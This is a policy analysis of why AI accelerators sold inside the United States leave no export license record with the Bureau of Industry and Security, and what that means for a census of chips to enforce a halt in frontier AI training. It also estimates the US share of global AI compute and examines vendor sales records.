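# AI chips sold inside the United States without an export license record

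## Why a domestic sale leaves no export license record

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are chips designed for training and running AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the more powerful ones, mainly to keep them from China. To ship them to a restricted destination, a seller applies for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. The application, the decision and any later reports make up an export license record. BIS has no such record for chips that go to a data center in Virginia or Texas, although most of the world's AI computing capacity appears to be in the United States.

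The missing records would matter a lot to a halt census, a government count of accelerators used to prepare or enforce a halt in frontier AI training. The census has to list the owner, site, type and number of chips in every group. The government needs to know the owner so it can address an order to switch the machines off, and the site so it can send inspectors. It needs to know the type because ten thousand accelerators from 2020 provide a very different amount of computing from ten thousand made in 2026.

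Analysts usually deal with that last problem by converting everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the rated arithmetic speed of a single Nvidia H100. The export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip scores 16,000 if it performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 4,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so a designer can't change the score just by switching number format. An H100 scores close to 16,000. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that agrees with this figure, putting 12 million TPP at about 750 H100s or H200s (the H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory).

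### Two servers from one factory

Suppose a factory in Taiwan builds two identical servers, each with eight H200s. One goes to a data center in Virginia and the other to a Malaysian cloud company in Johor.

US export rules apply to the Malaysia-bound server even though it has never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an advanced chip that a foreign factory makes with US technology is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. Shipping such chips to Malaysia has required a license since November 19, 2026. The shipper therefore applies to BIS and names the purchaser, consignee, end user, item, quantity and value. BIS approves the application, sometimes with conditions, or refuses it, and the parties keep their records for five years. If the server had shipped from California, the exporter would also have filed in the Automated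 Export System, the government's database of outbound shipments. If the Malaysian company later sells the server to another Malaysian user, that sale may also need a license.

The file on the Johor server lists the owner, the type of chip and the number of chips, and probably the approximate location, though a consignee's address can be an office rather than a data center. That is most of a census entry, and BIS got it as a by-product of deciding whether to allow the sale.

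BIS has no file on the Virginia server. An importer files a customs entry when the machine arrives, and the buyer and seller keep copies of their contract. Neither document goes through export licensing. If the Virginia owner sells the server to a company in Texas a year later, BIS doesn't learn of that sale either.

A domestic sale leaves no export license record because it isn't an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The codified text of *§ 734.14*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and the bureau's guidance defines "foreign" as any country other than the United States. The bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change of end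 use or end user within the same foreign country. A shipment from Taiwan to Virginia meets none of these definitions because it neither leaves the United States nor ends in a foreign country. Neither does a shipment from Virginia to Texas, which takes place entirely within the United States.

The definition of export covers two kinds of transfer inside the United States, but neither includes a sale of chips. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The rule covers know-how and source code, so a foreign engineer who works beside a rack of H200s doesn't turn the rack into an export. If someone in the United States transfers ownership or control of certain spacecraft to a foreign person, the bureau also treats that as an export, even if the spacecraft doesn't move. The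 drafters therefore knew how to write a rule about who owns hardware on US soil, but there is no such rule for chips.

BIS could not easily fix this by widening a definition. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority. That act authorizes the government to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and a general register of domestic sales would be hard to fit under any of the three.

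### Which foreign sales need a license

Many foreign sales also leave no license record. As of late November 2026, The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counted about 45 destinations where advanced GPUs need a license whoever the buyer is, up from about 40 before that month. Most are in the EAR's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the five additions as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Under a separate arrangement for the United Arab Emirates, most shipments need a license that BIS presumes it will grant, but shipments to a list of approved recipients need none.

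Two other license requirements apply worldwide. A license is required to export, reexport or transfer these chips "for an entity" that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Since November 19, a license has also been required when the supplier knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to such companies.

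Outside those cases, no license is needed, so a German company can buy ten thousand H200s for a building in Frankfurt without anyone applying to BIS. Under the new rule, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers who ship without a license must warn the recipient about later changes of use, and BIS expects them to keep records of the data center's checks on its own customers. Those records stay with the companies unless BIS asks for them.

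In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which came close to requiring a license for AI chip exports to the whole world. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes three tiers: close partners, exempt from licensing; most other countries, with limits on total computing power and a system of pre-approved data centers; and countries such as China and Russia, where BIS would presume denial. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes the rule as requiring a license for every destination, which slightly overstates how it would have worked in practice. The exempt tier held 18 partner countries and the United States itself, so even the broadest scheme that Washington has published would have left the Virginia server without a license record.

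BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Nothing took its place for a year and a half, a gap described in The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A draft replacement with tiers by cluster size went to other agencies in late February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft would have sped up approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs and required on-site inspections for medium-sized installations, but the Commerce Department withdrew it. BIS formally rescinded the original rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that also added the five countries.

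That rule exempts chips bound for the five new countries from licensing if the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the shipments are reported. Morrison Foerster says the exporter must report them, while Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), says US-headquartered recipients must report monthly. Either way, an American cloud company will appear in a regular report to BIS if it installs H200s in Johor, but not if it installs them in Virginia.

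| Movement of the server | Legal term | License needed, December 2026 | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Virginia | None | No | Nothing |
| Virginia owner to Texas owner | None | No | Nothing |
| Taiwan to Malaysia, Malaysian company | Reexport | Yes | License application |
| Taiwan to Malaysia, US-headquartered company | Reexport | No | Shipment report |
| Taiwan to Germany, German company | Reexport | No, unless it serves restricted companies above the threshold | Nothing routine |
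| United States to China, H200 | Export | Yes | Application, certifications and a US shipment total |

### Chinese owners, foreign renters and later exports

The definitions are harder to apply when the buyer has a Chinese parent. Suppose the Texas subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shenzhen orders a thousand H200s for a Texas data center. The worldwide rule on chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent seems to cover this sale, and BIS reads the phrase broadly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's position that the rule covers deals in which the Chinese company is the direct or indirect purchaser, or in which it remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

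But the phrase only qualifies the words before it. The rule requires a license for exports, reexports and in-country transfers for such an entity. A delivery to Texas is none of these, whoever owns the buyer, so the text of the rule does not require a license for the sale. A vendor's lawyers might still hesitate, because BIS maintains that its broad reading has always been the law, and Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about past data center deals "significant but contestable". If the subsidiary later sends the chips abroad, the license requirement applies.

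Renting is a separate problem, because the chips don't move. BIS's older position was that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning, which was that the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. It adds that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS believed it needed a new statute to go further.

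The November rule goes further for data centers abroad. The bureau describes the control as applying to data centers "wherever located" in one passage and to "overseas" ones in another, but the narrower reading is very likely right. The control still depends on an export, reexport or in-country transfer. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to data centers in third countries, and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the target as operators of "non-U.S. data centers". A Chinese AI company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia therefore exceeds the threshold of roughly 750 and triggers a license requirement, but it could rent 10,000 in Virginia without triggering one. The same rule removed the export classification for AI model weights, the numbers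 that make up a trained model, so taking the finished model out of the country can no longer require a license under that classification.

In the simplest case, someone buys a chip in the United States and exports it later. The owner becomes an exporter on the day the chip leaves. Whether the owner needs a license depends on the chip's ultimate destination. BIS treats a server that travels from Texas to Shanghai by way of Singapore as an export to China. An honest exporter applies for a license to ship to China but needs only an ordinary shipping declaration for Germany. The license application shows how many chips to subtract from a census of chips in the United States, though not necessarily which building they came from. Smugglers, whom US prosecutors have pursued in several cases, file nothing or file false information. Even when BIS learns of an export, its files don't document the chip's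 earlier years in the United States.

### The one domestic number BIS does collect

A rule on chip sales to China created an exception that took effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, BIS presumed that it would deny applications to export H200-class chips to China. The rule moved these applications to case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 (about 1.3 H100e) and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

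The applicant must certify, among many other things, how many units of the product have gone to commercial customers in the United States for end use there. BIS uses this number to cap exports. The combined TPP of the product sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the combined TPP shipped to US customers for US use, counting from the first commercial US shipment to the date of the application.

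For a single product, the TPP per chip cancels out, so the cap on chips to China can be calculated in units. If US customers have received 600,000 units at 16,000 TPP each, the total is 9.6 billion TPP. The cap is half that, 4.8 billion TPP or 300,000 units. Every two additional chips sold in the United States raise the cap by one chip.

The certification gives the government a count of domestic chips from an applicant that ought to know it. Of the four entries that a census needs, it supplies the chip type and a national count but not the owners or sites, because the applicant doesn't have to name a customer or an address. A total of 600,000 could mean that one company owns all the chips on one campus or that two hundred companies own 3,000 each.

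The count also leaves out some chips. It covers only products that somebody has applied to sell to China under this policy, so it excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, which are above the TPP ceiling. It excludes TPUs that Google builds for its own data centers because they never go to a commercial customer. It may exclude purchases by government agencies, depending on whether they count as "commercial". The figure is for cumulative shipments, so it still includes chips that have since burned out, gone into storage or left the country.

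Adding up certifications from different applicants would also be a mistake. The rule requires the total units of the product shipped in the United States, not just the applicant's own sales, so a server maker that applied to export H200 systems would presumably have to get Nvidia's figure and repeat it. Comparing applications for the same product by date would be more useful, because it would show how the total grew. There could be a fair number to compare, since the bureau expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more license applications a year.

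An applicant gains from counting generously, because a larger US total permits more exports to China. It could, for instance, include chips whose final location it has not checked. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. To check this one thoroughly, it would have to look at invoices or delivery records, which contain customers and addresses. But the rule doesn't require anyone to file those records, and it doesn't set up a standing list.

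Under the same rule, an independent laboratory must test a sample from every China-bound shipment, and must do so in the United States. The rule also applies only to exports from the United States; reexports from other countries still face a presumption of denial. H200s made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States before they can go to China under this rule, and counting all arrivals as domestic sales would wrongly include them.

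### What a purely domestic seller has to keep

A company that sells accelerators only to US customers for US use, and never applies to export them, has no reason to make the January certification. It is less clear whether the EAR require it to keep any records. The general recordkeeping duty in Part 762 covers exports, reexports that a party knows about, and other transactions subject to the regulations. A sale from one Virginia company to another seems to fall outside this duty, unless the seller knows that the buyer means to send the goods abroad. This is arguable, because hardware inside the United States is itself an item "subject to the EAR" even when nobody is exporting it. Even if the duty applies, the seller only has to keep records for five years and does not have to send BIS a list of its customers.

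Domestic sellers keep such lists anyway, for tax, warranty and billing. The January rule gives the large vendors a reason to keep better ones, because certifying how many chips went to customers "for end use in the United States" requires some idea of where the chips ended up. A chip vendor that sells through server makers may have to ask them where the machines went.

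## How much of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States

The size of this gap depends on where the world's accelerators are. There is no public list of their locations, only estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing used for AI. People who quote these estimates often confuse four quantities: chips vendors have sold, chips that are running, chips American companies own, and chips physically in the United States. A halt census has to count the last of these, which is the hardest to estimate.

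### Chips sold and chips running

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These chips make up the large majority of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, which has data from 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Epoch usually counts a chip when the vendor books the revenue, which happens on delivery to the vendor's immediate customer. That customer may be a server maker rather than the company that will run the chip.

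Nvidia's disclosures allow a rough check of Epoch AI's total. The company has said it shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, and Epoch compares its model of Nvidia's sales with those numbers. A Blackwell GPU is rated at slightly more than two H100s, so the two generations come to about 11 million H100e. Google's TPUs added almost 4 million by the end of the year. That makes about 15 million, not counting Nvidia's older chips or those from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch's total was about 16 million at the end of September. The figures match only loosely, partly because some Hopper GPUs were weakened versions for China, but Epoch's total is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two.

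How many of the 20 million were running is less certain. If installation takes one quarter, the 16 million H100e sold by the end of September were running at the end of 2025. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out accelerators, reported a gap of about three months between delivery and revenue in May 2025, and a gap of weeks by the end of that year. That favors the 16 million figure, although chips can also spend time at a server maker before they are delivered. A halt census would need both the total and the number running, because a chip in a warehouse could be running a month later.

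These figures are out of date because world capacity grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Epoch estimates that the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The total sold therefore rose from 12 million H100e by mid-2025 to about 31 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the capacity sold per quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If that rate holds, the total will be close to 50 million at the end of 2026.

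### Chips that American companies own

Epoch AI estimates that the largest US data-center owners, usually called hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

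The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates those separately, with a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would add about three percentage points to China's share. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a much larger total of about 2.8 million H100e, but that total covers all the computing China can use, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, some of which could be in the United States.

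Epoch AI assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, not to the customer. This matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of their hardware. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), they were using about 6.1 million, less than a third of what vendors had sold. A census of only the frontier developers would therefore miss most of the chips that could be used to train a frontier model.

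Ownership is also a poor guide to location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover location, and it notes that US hyperscalers fairly commonly build in other countries. A TPU that Google runs in Europe counts toward the 71 percent. Conversely, the Dutch company Nebius has announced a 300-megawatt data center in New Jersey, where the chips would be foreign-owned but inside the United States.

### Chips inside the United States

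The most quoted figure is that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU-cluster performance in May 2025, with China second at 15 percent. (A cluster is a large group of accelerators that can work together on one job.) It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose summary limits the claim to performance "in our dataset", though people who repeat the figure tend to omit those words. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, but their figure is not a separate measurement because it relies on the same cluster data.

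The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI cluster performance in early 2025, which is too little to determine the American share on its own. If it covers 20 percent of world capacity and 75 percent of that is American, the United States has between 15 and 95 percent of the world total, depending on where the unlisted clusters are. The 75 percent figure is a good estimate only if the unlisted clusters are spread across countries roughly as the listed ones are.

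The estimated US share of 75 percent could be too high or too low because the data are incomplete. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Small installations probably also get less publicity than very large ones, so a country that has mostly small ones would be nearly absent from the list. Both problems inflate the US share. But hyperscalers seldom announce what is in each of their buildings, and if most of their unlisted machines are in the United States, the true share could be higher than 75 percent.

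In October 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate based on customs records and domestic production data rather than announced clusters. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. According to yearly figures relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new capacity in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

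Those yearly figures can be used to calculate the US share of the whole stock at different dates. Epoch says the stock tripled during 2025, so about 6.7 million of the 20 million H100e were sold before that year and 13.3 million during it. About 11 million more were sold in the first half of 2026.

| Period | World sales, million H100e | Share to the US | To the US, million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
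| Through 2024 | 6.7 | 62% | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 72% | 9.6 |
| First half of 2026 | 11 | 78% | 8.6 |
| Total by mid-2026 | 31 | 72% | 22.3 |

The US share was therefore about 69 percent at the end of 2025 and 72 percent by mid-2026. The mid-2026 figure matches Epoch's headline figure, so Epoch's sales and import estimates are consistent with each other, though either could still be wrong. The US share of the total stock will keep rising as long as the US share of new chips is higher.

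Countries other than the United States and China have 10 percent of the world's capacity in the cluster list and about 18 percent in the customs estimate. The list's biggest omission may therefore be ordinary data centers in places like Europe and Japan, rather than Chinese ones. This comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different dates, and China's share of the stock has been falling.

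A country's share also depends on the unit of measurement. China received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips in this period but less than 10 percent of the computing capacity, because its chips are weaker on average. Measuring how well chips run AI agents would further raise the shares of countries with new hardware. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the Blackwell generation supplied 73 percent of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. Peak arithmetic speed seems a reasonable unit for a halt in training, but inspectors would still count physical chips.

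### From ownership to location

Another way to estimate the US share is to start from ownership and ask how much of each owner's stock is at home:

**US share = sum over owners of (owner's share of world stock × fraction of that owner's chips in the United States)**

The simplest estimate divides owners into two groups, the hyperscalers with 71 percent and everyone else with 29 percent. It assumes that the hyperscalers keep 70 to 90 percent of their chips in the United States and that the others keep 20 to 40 percent there.

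- Low case: 0.71 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.20 = 0.555, or about 56 percent.
- High case: 0.71 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 0.40 = 0.755, or about 76 percent.

The ownership shares are Epoch's estimates, but the domestic fractions are assumptions because none of the five hyperscalers appears to publish how many accelerators it has in each country.

It is possible to do a little better with the other 29 percent. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 550,000 H100e at its two sites in Memphis, Tennessee. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock and all of it is in the United States. The 5 percent that Chinese companies own is mostly in China, so its domestic fraction is close to zero. That leaves about 21 percent in a mixed group that includes CoreWeave, smaller clouds, governments and ordinary companies around the world. If *f* is the fraction of hyperscaler chips in the United States and *g* is the same fraction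 for the mixed group, then:

**US share = 0.71*f* + 0.03 + 0.21*g***

With *f* still between 70 and 90 percent and *g* between 30 and 70 percent, the result ranges from 59 to 82 percent. This range is wider than the first but probably reflects the uncertainty better, because very little is public about the mixed group.

The formula is more useful for working backward to *f* from the 69 percent that the customs figures give for the end of 2025. If the mixed group keeps 30 percent of its chips in the United States, the hyperscalers must keep about 84 percent of theirs there. If the mixed group keeps 70 percent, the hyperscalers need to keep only 72 percent. Both results fall within the assumed range of 70 to 90 percent, so the customs and ownership estimates are at least compatible, but the range is so wide that this is a fairly easy test to pass.

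### Nvidia's revenue and national electricity use

Nvidia's revenue by country does not show where its AI chips are located. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 47 percent of its revenue to the United States, 18 percent to Singapore, 16 percent to Taiwan and 13 percent to China, even though China has more AI chips than Singapore.

Nvidia's accounts for that year classified revenue by the billing address of its direct customer. Many companies have their invoices sent to Singapore, but Nvidia reported that less than 2 percent of its revenue came from goods it shipped there. A server maker with a Taiwanese billing address may be building racks for a data center in Ohio, and an American company may be billed at home for chips it installs in Ireland. The totals also include gaming GPUs and leave out the TPUs and Trainium chips that make up much of Google's and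 Amazon's fleets. The 47 percent is compatible with a US share of 70 percent, but also with many other shares.

Electricity use at least reflects where the machines are. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) put the United States at 45 percent of the world's data-center electricity use in 2024, China at 25 percent and Europe at 15 percent. But these figures cover all data centers, including those that handle email, banking and video, which are spread more evenly around the world than AI computing is. Older chips also use more electricity for the same amount of computing, which raises the share of countries with older hardware. The US share of AI computing capacity is therefore probably well above 45 percent.

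TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* reports a ranking by the research firm Synergy in which 15 of the 20 largest hyperscale data-center markets are in the United States. That 75 percent doesn't measure the American share of AI computing capacity, because the markets differ greatly in size and the ranking covers general cloud computing as well as AI.

### The 39.6 million figure

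A much larger number for the United States has been circulating since 2025. The data-graphics site Voronoi (2025) reported that the country already had about 39.6 million H100e of computing capacity. This can't be right, because vendors had sold only about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of that year.

The number seems to come from TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which gives 39.7 million H100e in 187 American clusters and cites Epoch's cluster dataset. That dataset includes planned clusters as well as existing ones. Its largest American entry, at 20 million H100e, is a rumored Meta campus that Epoch AI marks as "Unlikely" and dates to about 2030. Adding up the largest planned entries for each country nearly reproduces the circulated totals:

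| Country | Circulated total, million H100e | Largest planned clusters in Epoch's list, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.6 | 36.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | More than 23 | 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | More than 7 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Some of these entries also overlap. For instance, the second phase of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is listed with about 300,000 chips, including the 100,000 from the first phase, so adding the two phases counts those 100,000 chips twice.

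The mistake is visible from the chip counts, even without the dataset. Voronoi credits the United Arab Emirates with 23 million H100e from about 188,000 chips, which would make each chip as fast as 120 H100s, and no such chip exists. Many of the planned entries have an estimated capacity but no chip count, so they raise the capacity total but not the chip total.

Including planned clusters distorts the US share as well as the total. In Voronoi's numbers, the United States has about half of the world's capacity because the planned campuses in the Gulf are so large. Subtracting the planned 36.6 million H100e from the American total leaves at most 3 million for clusters that existed in 2025. If these were three-quarters of the existing capacity on the list, the whole list held no more than 4 million H100e, while vendors had sold about 12 million, which also suggests that the list leaves out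 much of the existing capacity.

The figure of 39.6 million H100e may soon look more believable. If world sales reach 50 million H100e by the end of 2026 and the United States has 72 percent of them, the American total will be about 36 million. Using 39.6 million as a baseline for 2025 would still be wrong, because the United States would then appear to have added almost no capacity since.

### The US share and the rest of the stock without a license record

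The United States probably had between 65 and 78 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2026, with 72 percent as the best single estimate. The customs data deserve the most weight because they cover shipments that nobody announced. The ownership formula gives a wider range with about the same center. Based on sales of 31 million H100e, the 65 to 78 percent range equals 20 to 24 million H100e in the United States, some of it not yet installed.

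The share of the world's stock without an export license record is larger than the US share, because many chips abroad don't have one either. About 10 percent of the stock is in China, where neither Huawei's chips nor smuggled chips went through US licensing. Most of the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought legally were designed to stay within the export limits of the time. About another 18 percent is in other countries, where many of the chips needed no license when they arrived.

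No public source gives the fraction of AI chips outside the United States that have an export license record. Assuming it is between 10 and 40 percent, the foreign chips without a record make up another 17 to 25 percent of the world's stock, or about 5 to 8 million H100e. Together with the chips in the United States, they would bring the share of the world's AI computing capacity without a record to roughly nine-tenths or more.

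## What sales contracts and vendor files show

Almost all of these chips have a commercial record, even where BIS has no file, because someone had to order, pay for and ship them. But the records are spread across many private companies, most of which track a chip for only one leg of its journey.

### From Nvidia to a rack in Virginia

The owner of the Virginia server with eight H200s probably didn't buy the GPUs from Nvidia. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, separates direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, which buy Nvidia's products through the direct ones. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, system integrators (companies that assemble and install complete systems), and some cloud companies and AI developers.

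Usually, a server maker sends Nvidia a purchase order, and Nvidia ships the GPUs with an invoice and a packing list. The H200s for this kind of server come eight to a baseboard, the circuit board that connects them. Nvidia's invoice lists the right model and quantity, but the buyer is the server maker and the address is a factory's.

The server maker installs the baseboard and gives the finished server its own serial number. Factories normally keep a build record that links this number to the serial numbers of the parts inside. A census would need that record because later documents tend to list servers rather than GPUs.

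The server maker then sells the machine to the final owner, directly or through a distributor. This sale produces a second set of orders, invoices and packing lists, and someone signs for the delivery. The owner may also register the server for warranty or support, often giving the site's address so that a technician knows where to bring a replacement part.

The table shows what these documents usually contain. This is ordinary commercial practice rather than law, so contracts differ.

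| Document | Model and quantity | Serial numbers | Buyer | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order to Nvidia | Yes | No | Server maker | Factory |
| Nvidia's invoice and packing list | Yes | Usually, sometimes in a separate file | Server maker | Factory |
| Final owner's purchase order | Yes | No | Owner or its financing company | Intended site |
| Server maker's invoice and packing list | Yes | Servers usually; GPUs through the build record | Distributor or owner | Site, warehouse or pickup point |
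| Delivery receipt | Often only boxes or pallets | Sometimes | Whoever signs | Place of handover |
| Warranty or support registration | Yes, for registered machines | Yes | Registered user | Often the site |

Purchase orders are the least reliable of these records for counting chips, because companies change or cancel them. Epoch AI's notes on chip ownership cite a 2025 Financial Times report that Oracle would buy 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The phase of the site meant for those chips was still unfinished in April 2026. Several other large buyers canceled or delayed GB200 orders when the racks overheated. A census based on orders would have counted all of these chips too early, including some that never arrived.

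### What Nvidia knows about its indirect customers

One direct customer accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 and another for 14 percent. The note doesn't name either, but the larger one must be headquartered in the United States. Its purchases came to about $47.5 billion, while Nvidia attributes only $42.3 billion to all customers headquartered in Taiwan and less than that to China or anywhere else outside the United States. The customer is either a server maker or a cloud company buying for itself. If it is a cloud company, Nvidia's invoice already has the final owner's name on it, though the address could be someone else's factory, because some direct customers hire outside integrators to finish their systems.

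In late 2025 Nvidia began assigning revenue to countries by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the billing address, and it recalculated the earlier years. The new method alone raised the US share for fiscal 2025 from 47 to 59 percent and China's from 13 to 19 percent, while Singapore became part of an "Other" category that totals about 3 percent. The new figures are slightly better evidence of who buys the chips, but Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may be somewhere else.

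Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. That is at most $32 billion, or 15 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, and the estimate doesn't separate the two regions.

Nvidia also reports how much of its data-center revenue comes from hyperscalers, which was slightly over half in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that this includes chips the hyperscalers bought through server makers, and the assumption is reasonable, since so much of Nvidia's hardware passes through intermediaries that direct purchases alone could hardly reach half. Nvidia must then have some way of assigning a server maker's purchases to the companies that will own the machines. (How far such revenue shares can support estimates of each owner's stock is a question for company accounts.)

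All this suggests that Nvidia knows its biggest final customers by name and roughly how much each one buys. It could produce all these figures without a list of buildings, and nothing in them indicates that it has one. It probably knows much less about its smaller indirect customers, except when an order attracts attention and its staff try to verify the buyer.

### Where the paper trail breaks

Even a complete set of invoices from every intermediary would go out of date. Large orders arrive in stages over many months, so the contract overstates what the owner has until the last delivery. Some hardware has also not yet reached a final owner. Nvidia had $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and server makers held additional inventory.

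When a company leases, the owner and the operator are different parties. Oracle largely leases its data centers, so a delivery address may lead inspectors to a landlord who owns none of the chips. xAI shares ownership of its Colossus 2 site in Memphis with outside investors. The buyer on an invoice could be a bank or investment vehicle, while another company runs the servers and a third rents time on them. The operator is often the one who can switch the machines off in response to a halt order.

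CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes a lease by RiCloud AI, a data-center company in San Jose with a Chinese parent. RiCloud is one of Nvidia's preferred partners, and Nvidia classifies its purchases as American sales. According to Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*, RiCloud agreed in 2026 to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. An invoice to RiCloud in San Jose would not show who is using those servers or where. The US government has not accused RiCloud of wrongdoing.

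Resale can move far more chips. Aivres, the second company in the CBS investigation and also from California, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records. About $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of a GB200 rack at less than $50,000 per GPU, so $3 billion would buy roughly 60,000 GPUs, or about 150,000 H100e. That is about 1 percent of the US stock at the end of 2025. A census based on Nvidia's list of sales to American companies could count all of these GPUs as being in the United States.

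Those servers went to two companies in Malaysia, one of them Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The allegation is relevant here mainly for its method of comparing a vendor's sales with the machines on site.

If an owner moves a server between two of its own buildings, there is no new invoice because there is no sale. The owner may update the address on the support registration, or may not do so until something breaks. Repairs also make records out of date, though this is a smaller problem, because a replacement GPU has a different serial number from the one that failed.

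Scrapping chips can leave even less of a record. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022. Epoch AI has to assume that the company retired about half of them during 2023, but the original invoices would still list them all.

### Chips that Google and Amazon use themselves

Google's TPUs skip most of this chain. There are manufacturing invoices for them, but no sale to a final customer. At the end of 2025, TPUs supplied almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100 equivalents of computing power (Epoch AI's range is 3.1 to 4.5 million). That is nearly a fifth of the world's stock (16 to 23 percent).

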